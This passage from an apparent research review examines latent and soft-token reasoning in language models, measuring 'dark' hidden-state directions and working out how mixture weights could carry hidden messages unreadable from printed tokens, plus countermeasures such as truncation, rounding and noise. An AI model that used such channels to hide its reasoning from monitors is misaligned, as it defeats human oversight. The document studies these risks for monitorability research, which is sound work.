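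In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a step as rooted in natural language only if, among other conditions, no gradient from later steps has passed through it during training. They argue that such gradients would change what the step represents in ways that match no human meaning. They are less concerned about reinforcement learning on tokens, because it mostly searches among outputs that come from pretraining. They argue from the mechanism, without an experiment to support it, but their argument gives the same contrast as the formulas.

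### What limits the effect of these gradients

Coconut and CODI start from pretrained models, whose layers are already trained to process token embeddings. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps when E and W are the same matrix. Picking the top token and looking up its embedding then amounts to replacing h with a nearby row of that matrix, so feeding back h itself is a good approximation if h is close to that row. In that case, the next step will at first respond to h much as it would to the token. Its response to changes in h along dark directions, though, is whatever pretraining happened to produce.

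Losses on written text are another restraint, because the same weights produce both the text and the thoughts. Sheffield and colleagues observe that the middle layers of ordinary transformers constantly receive gradients from later positions, yet the text stays readable because training also pushes the output to imitate human writing. Coconut has less of this pressure by its last stage, when only the answer remains in words, while CODI keeps it throughout training. CODI's penalty on the distance from the teacher's hidden states doesn't involve W, so it reaches dark directions at full strength, but it pulls them towards states that came from written reasoning.

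Backpropagating through a long chain of thoughts also takes a lot of memory and computation, which is why Coconut has stayed at about six thoughts. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a less demanding scheme, which keeps ordinary tokens and adds the previous step's top-layer state to the next input. It processes the whole text several times in parallel, and k passes train the feedback over k − 1 steps. The paper reports that passes beyond the third changed neither the hidden states nor the loss. This suggests that the trained model used only about two steps of feedback, although the design allows a chain as long as the text.

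### Reinforcement learning on continuous thoughts

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer, so it could move thoughts away from the written solutions that Coconut and CODI learned from. But continuous thoughts are normally deterministic. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that a given context always produces the same soft token, so reinforcement learning has no alternatives to explore. There is also no log-probability for REINFORCE to differentiate.

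Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved both problems by adding Gaussian noise to each soft token. If x is the input without noise, x̃ the input with it, and s the standard deviation of the noise, then

log p(x̃) = −‖x̃ − x‖² / 2s² + constant

The gradient with respect to x is (x̃ − x)/s². Training moves x towards x̃ when the noisy thought leads to a correct answer, and away from x̃ when it leads to a wrong one. The noise is equally large in all directions, so up to this point the method treats dark and visible directions alike. For a soft token, the gradient then passes back from x to h through the embedding table, the softmax and W, which shrinks its dark part. This shrinkage would not occur if x were the hidden state itself, as in Coconut.

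Butt and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters this way, with chains of up to 512 soft tokens. After training on GSM8K, the smaller Llama model solved 77.2% of test problems, against 75.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference within the margin of error. Given 32 attempts per problem, it solved 97.9%, against 94.1%. For these scores, the models reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, which generally worked best regardless of training method. The models could evidently use what they had learned from soft tokens when reasoning in ordinary ones, so it probably didn't depend on content that only the mixtures could carry. The noise may have contributed to this, since a signal has to be large enough to survive it.

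You, Liu and colleagues (2026) later applied reinforcement learning directly to the vectors of Coconut and CODI in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*. They varied the vectors using dropout, which switches off a random tenth of a network's units. At each thought, they ran the model four more times to estimate the average and spread of the possible vectors, then scored the actual vector with a Gaussian formula like the one above. That score doesn't depend on W or the vocabulary, so training can reach every direction in which dropout produces some variation. GPT-2 with Coconut improved from 34.1% to 35.6% accuracy on GSM8K. Gains were usually larger when the models had eight attempts, reaching 12 points in one case.

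You et al. also estimated how many independent directions the thoughts in a chain covered. The number fell after reinforcement learning for every model and dataset they tried, even though training had access to the whole space. However, the count doesn't distinguish dark directions from visible ones. Reinforcement learning also searches the space inefficiently, because it uses a single score to evaluate a random change to hundreds of entries in every thought at once.

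Designs differ in how much access they give reinforcement learning to the vectors. *LanteRn* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, treats its vectors as part of the computation behind the text that follows and assigns them no probability. The gradient of that text's log-probability can therefore flow back through the vectors, as in Coconut's supervised training. *TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses visible text to train the modules that produce latent vectors and then freezes them, so reinforcement learning only trains the decision of when to call them.

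A model tends to fail when its reasoning vectors are very different from familiar ones. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which adds noise to the mixture weights, reports that unfamiliar soft tokens can make reasoning repetitive or degrade it. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) had to start from a model that had already learned latent reasoning under supervision, and to exclude attempts that never finished. With both measures, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 4 points on hard maths problems, using chains less than a third as long, so instability may not be a lasting obstacle. Even when reinforcement learning improves scores, the improvement need not come from the thoughts. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), it raised a chess model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but replacing the thoughts with noise made no difference before or after this training.

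The gradient through a continuous thought does not depend on whether a reader can see the result, so training can easily use dark directions, but nothing in these formulas favours them over other directions. The dark space makes up 5% of the dimensions, so it would hold about 5% of the useful content if that content were spread evenly over the whole vector. A much larger share would need another cause, such as layers that respond unusually strongly to dark directions or a penalty on thoughts that decode to unreadable tokens.

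## Measurements in ordinary language models: do barely visible directions do any work?

Xu measured how much hidden states in ordinary language models vary between documents shortly before the last layer, and found that the dark directions account for 1.5 to 6.6 times their even share of the variation, depending on the model. This variation could still be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test this, researchers remove, swap or rescale the dark part of a hidden state and see which abilities get worse.

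### A place to put spare attention

Cancedda started from the idea that a model might store long-range information about a text in the dark space, where it would barely affect next-token prediction. Experiments on Llama 2 models suggested a more mundane use for the space.

At every position, an attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Models learn to put the unneeded attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink works best if what the heads read from it barely affects the prediction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the fourth layer writes a very large vector at the first position, almost all of it in the dark space. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it.

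Filtering out dark directions right after that layer made the model's writing incoherent. Given a prompt about bear-watching in Alaska, the model produced strings of single letters and abbreviations. When the filter kept the darkest 5% and removed somewhat less dark directions instead, the model wrote sensible sentences about grizzly bears.

To check that the first token was responsible, Cancedda replaced the dark part of each hidden state with the dark part from the same position in a different text. Nothing comes before the first token, so its hidden state is the same in every text, and the swap leaves the sink intact while disturbing every other position. The large jump in prediction error disappeared with this swap, but came back when Cancedda filtered only the first position. Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves to make the sink possible.

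Some later tokens didn't quite fit this pattern. They also draw attention from many positions, and from about the thirteenth layer on they had unusually large dark components, but these components hardly resembled the first token's vector. It is unclear from the experiments whether these tokens are additional sinks or something else.

### Signals that regulate confidence

The confidence-lowering neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found show another function of the dark space. To show that these neurons act through normalization, the researchers fixed each one at its average value and measured how much the model's error changed, then repeated the test with the normalization's divisor frozen. For six such neurons in the smallest GPT-2, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, it made no significant difference.

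The researchers also tested how one of these neurons behaves on repeated text by having GPT-2 read 100-token passages, each twice in a row. A model can predict the second copy with great confidence, which is risky if the repetition suddenly stops. When the researchers kept the neuron from rising above its average for the first copy, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also made the neuron less active, so it responds to something specific about the text.

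*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) links the same kind of neuron to whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from facts stored in its weights. Switching these neurons off changed the model's source more often than switching off random sets of neurons did.

Similar signals turn up when researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder instead of starting from individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Most features are active on few tokens, but some are active on more than a tenth of them, and people had suspected these dense features were faults of the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that the dense features cover from the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and retrained the autoencoder. It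 learned hardly any dense features this time, so the original ones must have reflected something in the model.

About 40% of the dense features in one late layer lined up with the ten least visible directions of the unembedding matrix. Removing some of them changed the entropy of the predictions far more than removing random features did, but this effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalization. Others had a negligible effect on entropy, and their purpose is unknown. Sun and colleagues report that these features mostly promote junk tokens that rarely appeared in training, so someone reading a list of those tokens would probably take it for noise.

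### Carrying information from the text

A confidence signal carries little information, and an attention sink can work with almost none. Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether the dark space holds more than that in Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, each with 205 dark directions out of 4,096. They never altered the first token's hidden state, so the attention sink can't explain their results.

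Their first experiment used sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. A model can predict the second half only by finding the matching place in the first half and copying what came next, which models normally do almost perfectly. In four consecutive layers at a time, the researchers gave each hidden state h the dark component of the hidden state h′ at the same position in a different sequence:

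ĥ = h_visible + h′_dark, rescaled to the length of h

Damaging a model in almost any way might make it worse at copying, so for each group of layers the researchers also swapped a band of directions from the middle of the singular value spectrum. They chose the size of the band so that this swap raised the model's error on Wikipedia text as much as the original swap did.

In Qwen3-8B, dark swaps starting between layers 4 and 20 reduced copying accuracy almost to zero, by up to 95%. The control swaps left it largely intact. Dark swaps reduced Llama's accuracy less, but still more than the control swaps did. Swapping only 64 or 128 dark directions in Qwen also impaired copying, but less.

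Every sequence has the same layout, so the replacement component should still encode the correct position and whether the repeat has begun. Only information specific to the sequence, such as which tokens came earlier, can be wrong. This is good evidence that the dark space carries content about the text, although a mismatched component could also disrupt the attention heads even if the dark space did not hold that content.

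The second experiment used ordinary language. NQ-Swap pairs each question with a passage that has been altered to give a different answer. One passage credits Gyanendra of Nepal with the leading role in *Crocodile Dundee*, which Paul Hogan played. A model that relies on the passage should assign a higher probability to "Gyanendra of Nepal" than to "Paul Hogan". ConflictQA works in a similar way. For comparison, three sets of yes/no questions about cities, sports and celebrities come with no passage, so the model has to recall stored facts.

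Natural texts vary in length, so the researchers shuffled the dark components among the positions of a single text instead of swapping them between texts. The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the expected answer after the researchers shuffled either the dark components or a matched middle band in layers 20 to 23. The expected answer is the one given in the passage for NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, and the true answer for the rest.

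| Questions | Qwen, unaltered | Qwen, middle band | Qwen, dark | Llama, unaltered | Llama, middle band | Llama, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

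In Qwen, the dark shuffle nearly destroyed the model's preference for the passage but barely affected its recall of facts. The middle-band shuffle did roughly the opposite. Matching the general damage from shuffling the 205 dark directions required shuffling 2,648 middle-band ones, which suggests that the dark directions have an unusually large effect for their number.

Llama shows the same pattern more weakly. In layers 16 to 19, its score on NQ-Swap fell further, to 0.54, against 0.88 for the control. The effect may be stronger in Qwen because Qwen3-8B is one of the models in which Xu found singular values near zero, but nobody has tested this. Those near-zero directions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since there are only two of them and the effect in Qwen kept growing as the researchers shuffled more directions. In layers 20 to 23, Qwen's NQ-Swap score was 0.76 with 32 directions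 shuffled, 0.63 with 64 and 0.37 with 128.

The table makes the comparison between passages and stored facts look cleaner than it is. The factual questions are short, so there is less for a shuffle to disturb. Shuffling also moves information between positions, which could disrupt how a model tracks word order. This is probably why the control shuffle in early layers also made the models less likely to follow the passage. The copying experiment avoids this problem because it kept every component at its original position. Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case, at least for Qwen.

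The researchers also scored a third answer to each NQ-Swap question, one found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. After the dark shuffle, this answer and the remembered one both became more likely, by almost the same amount. So without the dark space, the model apparently loses information about what the passage contained and favors any plausible answer, rather than switching from the passage to memory.

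These results contradict Cancedda's measurements less than they might seem to. In both studies, swapping dark components between texts raised the average error on ordinary text only a little in most layers. Most words in ordinary text can be guessed without copying from far back, so the average can hide the loss of one specific ability. The newer results do contradict the conclusion that the dark space is mainly for attention sinks. They revive Cancedda's initial idea that a model keeps information about the text where it won't interfere with predicting the next word.

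That would also be an innocent reason for the information to be there. Training never rewarded these models for hiding it from a reader, and they used it to give an answer that appears openly in the output. Kuleshova and colleagues do not know the mechanism, but they suspect that dark directions help steer the attention heads, which would explain why disturbing those directions hurts retrieval most.

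### What the size of the dark component indicates

If the dark component carries information from the text, a model that is relying on the text might have a larger one. Kuleshova and colleagues call the relative size the dark matter ratio:

DMR = ‖h_dark‖ / ‖h‖

The researchers tested whether changing the ratio between the dark and visible components changes behaviour. In layers 20 to 23, they multiplied the dark component by 1 + α and the visible one by 1 − α, then restored the original length. This made both models more likely to follow a conflicting passage, although in Llama the benefit peaked at an α of about 0.2 and then declined. Shrinking the dark component made both models less likely to follow the passage. Enlarging the middle band instead had little effect in Qwen. In Llama it made the model less likely to follow the passage, perhaps because enlarging the middle band shrinks everything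 else, including the dark space.

The ratio can also help detect summaries and answers that stray from their source. Detection is scored by the chance that an unfaithful response is rated more suspicious than a faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On questions answered by Llama-2-7B, using a low dark matter ratio as the warning sign scored 0.72. The same calculation scored 0.50 with middle directions and 0.52 with random directions. Combined with a measure of how strongly the model draws on stored knowledge, the ratio scored 0.58 to 0.77 across models and tasks, which is competitive with other detectors but far from reliable. The ratio also measures only the size of the dark component, not what information it holds.

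Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, go further and call the bottom 5% of directions a "reasoning subspace". They argue that this subspace contains the model's reasoning, and that the unembedding matrix discards it while turning the rest of the hidden state into words. A detector they trained on the subspace recognized false answers to trivia questions with a score of 0.93. This shows that the subspace holds information about whether an answer is right. But a trained detector can find information that the model never uses, and a sign that an answer may be wrong is not the same as reasoning.

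Hu and colleagues also report that removing these directions barely changes which tokens the model ranks highest. Xu repeated the removal on Llama-3.1-8B with different texts and scoring, and found that the model's top token stayed the same in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same size. The part for words and the part for thinking are therefore much less separate than the name implies.

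### Steering vectors that decode to nonsense

Vocabulary projection can also miss information the model uses for reasons unrelated to small singular values. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without instructions or examples. To make one for capital cities, Nadaf averaged a model's hidden states over inputs with worked examples of the task and subtracted the average over inputs without them. Adding the difference to the hidden state of a new prompt made the model more likely to answer with the capital.

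The study covered 12 tasks, from plurals to Spanish translation, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task and model, Nadaf compared how often adding the vector produced the right answer with how often that answer appeared among the top ten tokens decoded from the unsteered hidden states. Both rates exceeded 10% in 58 of the 72 combinations. In ten, steering worked but the answer was not readable at any layer, and three showed the reverse. In the most striking case, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88% of the time with the vector added, although the capital reached the top ten in at most 5.6% of cases.

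That gap probably exaggerates how much the projection misses. The two rates come from different runs, and an unsteered model that isn't doing the task need not represent the answer. Nadaf also projected the steered states, and the best score for this task was still only 7.8%. But steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the projection was checked only for the first token. An answer that came first should have shown up at the last layer, where the projection matches the model's prediction, so many of the correct answers presumably came a word or two later.

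The vectors are better evidence. Some of those for past tenses, plurals and Spanish steered the model with more than 90% accuracy, yet their top tokens were fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf interprets these vectors as instructions for a computation, which later layers turn into an answer. Someone who judged one by its top tokens would wrongly conclude that it didn't work. However, the vectors work best in early layers, where hidden states are not yet in a form suited to the unembedding matrix, so a failure to decode there is less surprising than it would be in the final layers.

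Nadaf then trained a small network to find the answer in the unsteered states, and it succeeded in five of the ten unreadable cases. As a check, Nadaf trained the same kind of network on a version of each task with the answers randomly reassigned. This revealed a false success on object colours. The original network had the right colour among its ten guesses more than 80% of the time in every model, but the network trained on reassigned answers did at least as well, because there are few common colours.

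Nadaf describes some of the vectors as acting in directions orthogonal to the unembedding matrix, but didn't measure how much of each vector lies in the dark space. The vectors may instead be uninterpretable patterns spread over ordinary directions. Either way, someone monitoring the model can't tell from the list of top tokens what a vector will do.

### The last layer is different

The clearest evidence for dark information comes from the middle of the network, whereas a continuous thought in Coconut is the output of the last layer. Kuleshova and colleagues excluded the last four layers from their main experiments because dark swaps there damaged the models' language in general. In the last layer, the dark component was 58% as long as the whole hidden state in Llama and 77% as long in Qwen, compared with about 22% for a vector with no preferred direction. The unembedding matrix shrinks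 the dark component, but at that size it still made up 25% of the length of the logits in Llama and 11% in Qwen, so it was no longer invisible.

Xu found that the dark component of the final hidden state also affects which word comes next. Replacing it with its average changed the model's top token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes of the same size. Xu then took pairs of documents in which the second document's top token was the runner-up in the first, and copied the dark component from the second into the first. In nine of ten models, this moved the first document's odds between its two leading tokens towards the second document's odds more than random replacements did. So some of the information in the dark component at this layer concerns the choice between likely words, which a reader could see from the top tokens.

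Training doesn't reward an ordinary model for leaving information in the last layer's output for later steps, because those steps receive only the sampled token. Coconut and CODI pass that output to the next step, so their training can give the dark component a use that it never had in the models measured here. The confidence neurons in the smallest GPT-2 already write to the last layer, so a Coconut model built on it passes their signal to the next step from the start of training and can learn to use it.

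## Soft tokens: what the mixture weights can carry

Coconut passes its final hidden state straight to the next step, dark component included. In Soft Thinking, Zhang and colleagues pass on a soft token instead, an average of the token embeddings with the probabilities p(k) as weights:

x = Σ p(k) · e(k), with every p(k) ≥ 0 and Σ p(k) = 1

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the embeddings. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the hull would be the triangle with their embeddings at its corners.

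A soft token is a weighted mix of vocabulary embeddings, which makes it look safer than a Coconut thought. According to *SofT-GRPO*, models can process soft tokens without extra training because the tokens stay inside the convex hull of those embeddings. There is good evidence for some benefit of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, without training it to expect them, it solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems, but it solved 83% with soft tokens.

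Zhang and colleagues also call the resulting chains highly readable. This claim is weaker, because they print only the token with the largest weight at each step, while the next step receives the whole average. The printed chain for 43 × 34 is easy to read and multiplies 43 by 4 and by 30, then adds the results, using 96 tokens where ordinary reasoning took 157.

### One top word, many vectors

Suppose that in Carmen's problem one thought gives weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the tokens "30", "20" and "300", and another gives them 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. Both print as "30". The vectors differ by

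x − x′ = 0.10 · (e(20) − e(300))

which is zero only if "20" and "300" have the same embedding. A model could learn to use this difference as a note on whether the crosswords are finished.

Printing the weights would reveal the difference but not what it means. A soft token can also carry a much longer hidden message. Zhang and colleagues describe a soft token as keeping the full probability distribution, but their implementation keeps only the most likely tokens, and keeping 15 worked best for QwQ-32B. Even with the top token fixed, the other 14 can be ranked by weight in about 87 billion orders, which is enough to encode 36 bits, about twice what one sampled token can carry.

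Different weights can give the same vector. A GPT-2 mixture has 50,257 weights, while the vector has 768 entries. Fixing those entries and requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives 769 equations, so the weights can vary in 49,488 independent ways without changing the vector. This variation can't carry a message, because the next step receives only the vector.

Someone who knows which 15 tokens are in the mixture can normally solve for the weights, because there are far more equations than unknowns. This fails only when one of the embeddings is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. For example, if e(3) is halfway between e(1) and e(2), giving all the weight to token 3 produces the same vector as splitting it equally between tokens 1 and 2.

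The weights are also not free to vary independently, because the model computes them all from one hidden state. In a model that uses a single matrix W for both input and output, and keeps the whole vocabulary in the mixture, two different hidden states h and h′ always produce different soft tokens. The derivative of x with respect to h is WᵀSW, which is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the weights p. It follows that

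(h − h′) · (x − x′) > 0

unless every token has the same dot product with h − h′, in which case the two hidden states give identical probabilities anyway. In principle, then, x determines all the weights. In practice the covariance is close to zero when the model is confident, so recovering small weights from x would take more precision than the stored numbers have. With separate matrices there is no such guarantee.

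### What the convex hull limits

The hull is a looser restriction than it sounds. From the middle of a triangle one can walk in any direction, though only as far as the edge, and the same is true in 768 dimensions. Unless all the embeddings lie in one flat slice of the space, the differences between them span every direction, so for any direction v some combination of small weight changes moves the average exactly along v. The softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a small enough change makes none of them negative. The hull therefore limits how far a thought can move and leaves it free to move in any direction. (A mixture of 15 particular tokens can vary in only 14 directions, but the list changes from step to step.)

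*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an even looser restriction, defining a latent thought as any vector in the linear span of the embeddings, with coefficients of any sign or size. If the embedding table has full rank, every vector meets this definition. The actual restriction comes from the softmax used to compute the coefficients. The paper also reports that the singular values of several models' embedding tables fall off steeply, which suggests that the hull is much thinner in some directions than in others.

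The limit on distance matters most when input and output share one matrix. In that case x = Wᵀp, and its component along the singular direction v(i) is

v(i) · x = σ(i) [a(i) · p]

Both a(i) and p have length at most 1, so this component can't exceed σ(i), however large the dark component of the hidden state was. In the earlier toy model, thoughts A = (3, 1, 5) and B = (3, 1, −5) were 10 units apart. Their soft tokens, about (1.967, 0.032, 0.0097) and (1.960, 0.039, 0.0096), are only 0.01 apart. The dark component makes up 85% of the length of thought A but only 0.5% of the length of its soft token. Almost all of the remaining difference between the soft tokens lies in the first two coordinates, because the thoughts' third coordinates slightly changed the weights of tokens 1 and 2, and a hidden message would also have to use the weights.

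This protection has two gaps. First, Xu found that most dark directions have singular values well above zero, so the bound is usually much less strict in real models than in the toy. Second, the protection applies only to models that share the matrix. Models as large as those Zhang and colleagues tested (32 and 70 billion parameters) normally keep two matrices, so a direction that the output matrix shrinks may have ordinary size in the embedding table. The weights would still have to carry any signal along that direction, but the next step could receive it at full strength.

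Lv, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Tokens* that averaging embeddings loses meaning because hidden states usually lie outside the hull. Their method, DyLaR, subtracts the soft token from the hidden state, projects the remainder onto the vocabulary to get a second mixture, and adds a scaled version of that mixture to the soft token. One or two such corrections are enough. On four sets of knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.1% with DyLaR and 50.7% with Soft Thinking. The gain may not come entirely from leaving the hull, because DyLaR also returns to ordinary tokens whenever the model is confident.

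DyLaR's correction reopens the dark space only to a limited extent, because every piece it adds is another mixture of embeddings. With two corrections, the weights sum to at most about 2.5, so in a model with a shared matrix the dark component could grow to at most about 2.5 times the earlier bound. But a reader would need two or three token lists for each thought instead of one.

### Details that nobody asked about

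The weights could carry information only if the model's output contains more than the answer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how much more. The researchers showed images to three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B) and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes on the logits for that word to predict other facts about the image.

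One set of images had 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each containing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The other set had ordinary photographs. Each probe was tested only on images that were not in its training data. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three results columns are for the generated scenes, and the last is for whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else.

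| What the probe saw | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting other objects | Person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Logits for all forms of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 | 50% |
| Roughly the top 70 to 80 logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| Several hundred logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 | 92% |
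| Best hidden state | 85% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |

The probe detected people almost as well from several hundred logits as from the model's internal state. The other two models gave similar results, at 92% and 90%. The figures for colour are less surprising because many questions named the colour ("Is there a yellow sphere?"). But the probes still did well on attributes that the question did not mention, though they were somewhat less accurate than on those it did.

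This result doesn't apply directly to soft tokens, because these models wrote ordinary tokens. A probe reads logits, whereas a soft token weights each embedding by its probability. If an unlikely token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.00001, its logit rises by about 2.3, which a probe can easily detect, but the soft token moves by only 0.000009 times the distance between two embeddings. Models commonly store vectors with two or three significant digits, so rounding would erase most of that movement. A soft token can therefore carry much less information than the probes found, mostly through tokens with at least about 1% of the weight. As with any probe result, the model may also not use the information.

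Small amounts can add up over many steps, though. Nazir and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the next-token probabilities at 16 steps of output, and its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points when they gave it 32 steps. Morris and colleagues showed that even someone who sees only sampled text can estimate enough of the probabilities to attempt a reconstruction, by sampling many times. A soft-token chain on a hard problem can run to thousands of steps, and the model can look back at all of them.

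### Models trained to reason in mixtures

Soft Thinking uses models that were never trained to store information in the mixture weights. Deng and colleagues trained models to do this using Latent-SFT. They cut a written solution into short segments and put a placeholder after each one. The model turns the hidden state at each placeholder into a mixture of token embeddings, and is trained to reconstruct the rest of the solution from the question and the mixtures so far, without seeing the earlier written steps. In a second stage, the model learns to produce these mixtures from the question alone.

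On four sets of simpler maths problems, a Llama model with about a billion parameters averaged 55.8% with Latent-SFT, using 10.3 thoughts, and 53.8% with written reasoning, using 56.5 tokens. The average fell to 47.7% when Deng and colleagues fed back raw hidden states instead of mixtures. On the harder MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% with mixtures, 73.8% with written reasoning and 67.8% with hidden states. These comparisons within one method are more reliable than those with other systems. For example, Deng and colleagues' reproduction of CODI scored only 13.3% on grade-school problems, less than a third of what Shen and colleagues reported with the much smaller GPT-2.

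So keeping thoughts inside the hull need not reduce accuracy, and may even improve it. But each mixture in Latent-SFT replaces five or six written tokens, so the top token can't hold all the content. Deng and colleagues checked whether tokens from the written solution appeared among the corresponding thought's top K tokens, with K as high as 300. By this measure, most thoughts contained more than one written token. The test is generous, since it starts from the known solution and a list of 300 tokens will include many numbers by chance. Someone who didn't know the solution would have much more trouble picking out the relevant tokens, and would learn little from the top one.

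Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, loosen the mixture's connection to words further. Their model mixes vectors from a separate table of 12,288 entries instead of the full vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Each entry starts as a copy of the vector for a token common in maths texts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. One can still print the weights as a labelled list, but each label only names the token that its entry started from.

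Training has moved the entries only a little so far. When Koriagin and colleagues put the original entries back, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 74.3% to 70.1%. The trained entries evidently do something useful that the original tokens don't. Nothing in the training keeps them close to the original tokens, so longer training could make the labels steadily less accurate, and a reader who checked only the labels would not notice.

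### Truncating, rounding and sampling the weights

A developer worried about messages in the mixture weights could remove some of the information before the next step. The simplest way is to cut off the unlikely tokens, as Soft Thinking already does. The Apple study gives an idea of how much this removes. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but the 20 highest logits, their probe's accuracy at detecting people fell from 92% to 58%.

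*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tested whether removing the detail in the small mixture weights lowers performance. DiffusionGemma carries a vector, the soft token, for each position of the text from one pass to the next, alongside sampled tokens. The researchers kept either the eight most likely tokens at each position or only those above 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on coding, maths and science questions stayed the same. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled a word that ended up at or near that position, even in the first pass.

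This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need the long tail of unlikely tokens. But the remaining tokens kept their exact probabilities, so the example's weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would have passed through unchanged, and the experiment didn't test for information carried in the exact weights. The researchers also caution that they can't rule out opaque reasoning in the tokens they couldn't explain, which were more common when they kept the top eight regardless of probability.

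Limiting the vocabulary to the most common tokens does more damage than limiting it to the most likely tokens at each step. Koriagin and colleagues took a model trained on full-vocabulary soft tokens and restricted it to the 12,288 most common tokens in maths texts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 32.6% to 15.8%, even though the top 5,000 tokens make up almost 99% of such texts. Its reasoning chains also became about 40% shorter, so the model may have failed partly because it stopped reasoning too soon.

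Rounding could go as far as giving the top token all the weight. Coarse rounding that stops short of this may not help. Rounded to the nearest quarter, weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which makes the order of the second and third tokens easier to read. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that models not trained to use soft tokens would lose little if the top token got all the weight. In QwQ-32B, the entropy of the weights averaged 0.18 nats, about what two tokens with weights of 0.96 and 0.04 would give. Weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would give 0.80. When the researchers replaced the soft token at every fiftieth step with the embedding of its top token, the hidden states barely changed. When the weight was more spread out, it was usually split between prepositions or punctuation marks.

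The rough relative sizes of the weights do matter, because QwQ-32B evidently needs the top token to have much more weight than the others. When Zhang and colleagues gave the top five tokens equal weight, the model solved 7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 73% for the original weights under the same conditions.

Random noise disrupts the exact weights more directly. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added it in two ways. One draws new weights from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. The other adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the weights and applies a softmax again. The table gives average scores on eight sets of maths, science and coding problems.

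| Model | Ordinary sampling | Soft tokens | Soft tokens, Dirichlet noise | Soft tokens, Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

Scrambling the weights improved every model, which suggests that the exact values carried nothing important. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise disrupting the models' tendency to follow the top token. In their results, plain soft tokens scored lower than ordinary sampling, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 1 to 2.5 points on maths. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues reported the best of several settings for a rule that ends the reasoning early.

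Gumbel noise would also make the code in Carmen's problem unreliable. If the weights start at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the second token keeps a larger weight than the third in only two draws out of three. A model could still send the message by repeating it over many steps or by using larger differences between the weights. Noise therefore reduces the information the weights can carry but doesn't eliminate it.

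The models in these noise experiments were not trained to use the weights, so noise might hurt a model like Latent-SFT more. But when Deng and colleagues added Gumbel noise during training to the mixtures the model was learning to produce, average accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.8%. Their model is therefore unlikely to rely on very precise weights, and the accuracy gain gives developers a reason besides safety to add noise.

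## What decoding studies recover from continuous thoughts

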